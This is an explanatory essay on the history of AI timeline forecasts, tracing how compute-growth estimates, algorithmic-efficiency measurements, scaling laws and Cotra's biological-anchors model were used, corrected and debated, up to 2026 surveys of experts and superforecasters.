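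Carey also used the trend to forecast dates. He took a median estimate that simulating a brain requires 10¹⁸ operations per second and multiplied it by 18 years of life, which gives about 7 million petaflop/s-days. The trend would pass that milestone within three and a half years, around the start of 2022. But published estimates of the brain's requirements varied so widely that the trend might already have passed the milestone or might not reach it for decades. The milestone also mattered only if researchers had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person.

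That December, Ben Garfinkel wrote that the trend could just as well be bad news. If compute had grown faster than people realized, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they had thought, and the growth was also less sustainable. Anyone who believed compute was the main driver of progress should therefore expect a slowdown fairly soon. He noted that people in other sciences worry when research spending rises rapidly. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more to discover new medicines at a steady rate.

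Garfinkel's argument was a good reply to anyone who inferred short timelines from the growth rate of compute alone. It became weaker once researchers could measure how much the extra compute improved models, which OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" began to do in January 2020. That paper partly supported him, since it found steeply diminishing returns in loss, though not necessarily in ability.

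### Slower estimates

The largest runs soon fell below OpenAI's line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems and found two trends where OpenAI had fitted one. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. A group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times as much, and its compute doubled about every ten months. A single line through both groups rises too steeply, because it treats the jump to the very large systems as ordinary growth. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they had sorted the systems partly by intuition.

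Sevilla and several of his co-authors went on to found Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* explained more of the discrepancy. AlphaGo Zero and an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, had used most of their compute to simulate games, and including them made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward. The revised estimates are closer to one another than to OpenAI's:

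| Published | Systems covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, by OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| 2022, by Sevilla's group | Very large systems, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| 2024, by Epoch AI | Ten largest to date, since 2018 | About 5.8 months |
| November 2026, by Epoch AI | Largest language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, corresponds to fivefold growth per year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times.

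OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 65 months after DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown more than 500,000-fold by then. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 125 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Brockman's forecast to Congress was wrong by a factor of several thousand, and Carey and Garfinkel were right to doubt it. Growth still continued fast enough that xAI's Grok 4, in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, close to Carey's milestone for a human childhood. Grok 4 did not learn as efficiently as a child does, so reaching the milestone gave little evidence about his condition on the algorithm.

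The first figure, 3.4 months, stayed in use after it was corrected. Lohn and Musser (2022) still took it as their starting point in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and used it to argue that the growth could not last.

### Ideas converted into compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured progress in algorithms, as the earlier post had done for hardware. It came out in May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 paper, of which Tom Brown was also the first author. Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers from successive years and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

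The result depended on small choices. Adjusting how the learning rate fell during training often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If the original AlexNet run had stopped after 62 passes through the data, when it was nearly finished, the gain would have been 30-fold. Rates were very different on other tasks. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, with an interval of 3.6 to 25 months, which includes OpenAI's figure.

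Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the growth in raw compute between 2012 and 2018, which was 300,000-fold, by the 25-fold growth in efficiency, and estimated that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate speculative and declined to forecast whether either trend would continue.

For forecasters, effective compute was probably the more important of the two innovations. A sceptic could say that AI was waiting for new ideas, and no one can predict when those will come. Counting ideas as a multiplier on compute gives them a growth rate. Hernandez and Brown's measurement supports this for improvements on tasks that networks can already do. It does not cover the ideas that first make a task possible, which they could not measure but thought were probably the larger part of progress.

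### Grants, advice and jobs

The people who made these measurements and the people who used them knew one another. OpenAI thanked Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, in its 2018 post. Carey thanked Hernandez for discussions, Garfinkel thanked him for comments on a draft, and Sevilla's group thanked him too. These connections let critics consult someone who had done the original work, but they also meant that a few conversations could influence a large part of the field.

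Funding followed similar connections. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety more than to add to its budget. Its announcement disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

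Karnofsky's interest in early dates predated the grant. In May 2016 he wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, within 20 years. But the advisers he consulted for that judgment included Amodei and Christiano, who became important at OpenAI, so the foundation's view was never independent of them.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, mostly on training models with human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team became METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Daniel Kokotajlo held the belief before he worked at a laboratory. He had worked at AI Impacts, and in August 2021 he published a year-by-year story in which companies kept enlarging language models and finding uses for them. He joined OpenAI the following year, left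 in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a grantmaker before he joined OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that brought the scaling argument to investors and politicians.

### Branwen's essay

Gwern Branwen, who did not work at any laboratory, wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after reading the GPT-3 paper and experimenting with the model. He had been highly skeptical of scaling when he became interested in AI in 2004, and even in 2020 he had expected the gains to start shrinking at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 changed his mind because the gains continued past that point.

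*The Scaling Hypothesis* explains why better prediction should eventually require intelligence. A model with no information about text needs 8 bits to predict each character, and one that uses the frequency of each letter and space needs about 5. Learning vocabulary lowers this to 3 or 4 bits, and learning associations between words lowers it to below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny. For example, always choosing "she" for Janelle instead of guessing at random between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence. People predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen argued that the remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of everything the model still gets wrong, including cause and effect and other people's intentions.

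He had known this argument for years without finding it convincing. It shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but learning to predict that well might take more text than exists or an impossibly large network. Only OpenAI's results persuaded him that the required scale might be affordable.

Branwen mixed up units when he extrapolated those results. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in natural units, which are about 1.44 times larger. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by roughly a quarter, and OpenAI's compute formula gives nearly the same answer. Loss therefore falls more slowly than he thought, but a smaller reduction was enough to produce the new abilities that impressed him. His next step, a thousandfold increase in compute, would lower the loss by a further 28%.

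He then asked what a model with that loss could do, and said that he did not know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did. His essay gives no date for human-level AI, but it describes what the laboratories believed. Many readers got their picture of OpenAI from it, as a company making "a startup-like bet" that it knew an important secret, while its richer rivals did not believe it. DeepMind's Gopher soon made that picture out of date.

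### Cotra's model

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that combined four quantities to estimate when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative model.

| Quantity | Her assumption | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with 2020 methods | From about 10²⁴ operations to 10⁴¹ | Comparisons with biology, some combined with OpenAI's scaling measurements |
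| Progress in algorithms | The requirement halves every two to three years | Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, slowed down |
| Price of compute | 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, doubling about every two and a half years | Prices of chips |
| Spending on one run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years up to 1% of US output | Her judgment |

The low end of her range for compute is the number of operations a brain performs in about 30 years, at 10¹⁵ per second. The high end is an estimate of the operations performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. For three of her six comparisons, which fell between these, she imagined a neural network as large as the brain and used the measured behavior of language models to estimate how much training it would need. The three differed in how long the model had to think before anyone could tell whether it had done well, from about a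 second to months. The longer that takes, the more compute each training example needs.

A simplified version with single values shows how these assumptions yield a date. Suppose the requirement with 2020 methods is 10³⁴ operations, and that both the algorithms and the price of compute improve twofold every two and a half years:

1. By 2043 each has improved about 590-fold.
2. The requirement has therefore fallen to 1.7 × 10³¹ operations.
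3. A dollar buys 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations.
4. Spending has reached its ceiling of 1% of US output, about $410 billion if the economy grows 3% a year.
5. That sum buys 2.4 × 10³¹ operations, which is enough. A year earlier it was not.

The model gives 2040 if the compute requirement is ten times smaller and 2047 if it is ten times larger. With the original requirement, it gives 2038 if better algorithms halve the compute needed every 16 months, as OpenAI estimated, instead of every two and a half years. Because every input grows exponentially, even large disagreements about the requirement change the date only modestly, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

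Cotra assigned probabilities to her six comparisons, left some for the possibility that none was enough, and got a median of around 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021. He argued that for decades people had used biology to predict that AI was about 30 years away, and that the compute a brain or evolution used is a poor guide to what an unknown algorithm will need. His criticism applies to the first row of the table, which affects the forecast most and whose largest and smallest figures are not based on laboratory measurements. Cotra argued in defense that a very wide range, honestly weighted, is better than a guess made without one.

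### Extrapolating GPT-3's scores

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, then a researcher in Oxford, tried to fill the gap that Branwen had admitted. He plotted the eight GPT-3 models' test scores against their loss, rescaling each test so that chance was zero and a perfect score was one. The largest model scored roughly what the smaller ones suggested it would. Extending the curves, he estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought better methods might reduce that perhaps tenfold.

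GPT-4 reached that level sooner than Finnveden had forecast, mostly because training methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 64 times GPT-3's compute, and it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, one of the common-sense tests in the GPT-3 paper. Finnveden's forecast remains one of the few from that period that anyone can check, but it covered only performance on tests that OpenAI had chosen to run.

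### From a rule about loss to a date

Kaplan's team found in 2020 that, for a given method, ten times the compute cuts a language model's loss by about 11%. To predict from this when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster has to assume how fast compute will grow, how fast new methods will arrive, and that falling loss will keep bringing new abilities. The forecaster also needs to estimate how much compute it would take for those abilities to amount to human-level AI.

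In his essay, Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude of progress a year, and he added further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He compared GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, which he said made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He had decent evidence for the growth rates, but the date depends completely on the scale of school years, which lacked such evidence and had not been used in any scaling experiment.

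The laboratories' researchers had usually stated these assumptions more carefully. Hernandez and Brown declined to forecast, and the GPT-3 team expected next-word prediction alone to hit limits. Most of their caveats concerned whether lower loss brings greater ability and whether greater ability leads to human-level AI. A forecaster has to assume both to finish the calculation.

### How much of the evidence was the forecasters' own

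Forecasters at first repeated OpenAI's figure for the growth of compute, then corrected it. Sevilla's group published a slower growth rate. Open Philanthropy, which funded his early work, had a stake in the question but no reason to prefer a slower rate. Epoch AI's database covers many more systems than the 15 OpenAI used in 2018, but it still depends on what companies disclose. As they have disclosed less, its figures for the largest models have become estimates from indirect evidence.

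The evidence on loss came from the laboratories because nobody else could afford the training runs. DeepMind, a competitor, corrected OpenAI's formula in 2022, which was a better check than any forecaster could have made. Forecasters had the least evidence of their own on how loss relates to ability, and how ability relates to human-level AI. Cotra's biological comparisons came from outside the laboratories, but they were not evidence about neural networks.

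In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that ignored the scaling results. He treated AGI as a goal that researchers had pursued since 1956 without success, much as one might estimate the chance that a long-unsolved problem is solved in a given year. His central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036. The difference between his figure and Cotra's later ones is a rough measure of how much her forecasts depended on the compute argument.

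### Forecasters who did not adopt it

Most AI researchers did not reason this way, at least when Grace surveyed them. In 2016 their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2023, after ChatGPT, a similar survey gave 2047. Branwen took the earlier answers as proof that researchers had no model of progress. But the question set a high bar, and the same people gave much later dates when Grace asked when machines would do every job, so the wording explains part of the gap between their forecasts and the scaling forecasts.

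The same problem affects any comparison in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the views of an expert panel and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

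Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over the programming at a leading laboratory around the end of this decade, and to gain much broader abilities within a few years after that. They now rely less on the compute needed to match a brain and more on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which they projected in April 2026 would double every four to four and a half months. The two groups' dates are roughly 20 years apart, or somewhat less after allowing for their different milestones. Both groups have received money from Open Philanthropy or people close to it, so common funding did not make their forecasts agree.

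They disagree mainly about whether fast progress on tasks that testers can score will carry over to all of a profession's work, including the parts that are hard to score. The institute has acknowledged that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. A panelist can accept this and still answer 2050 if he thinks benchmarks are easier than the rest of the work.
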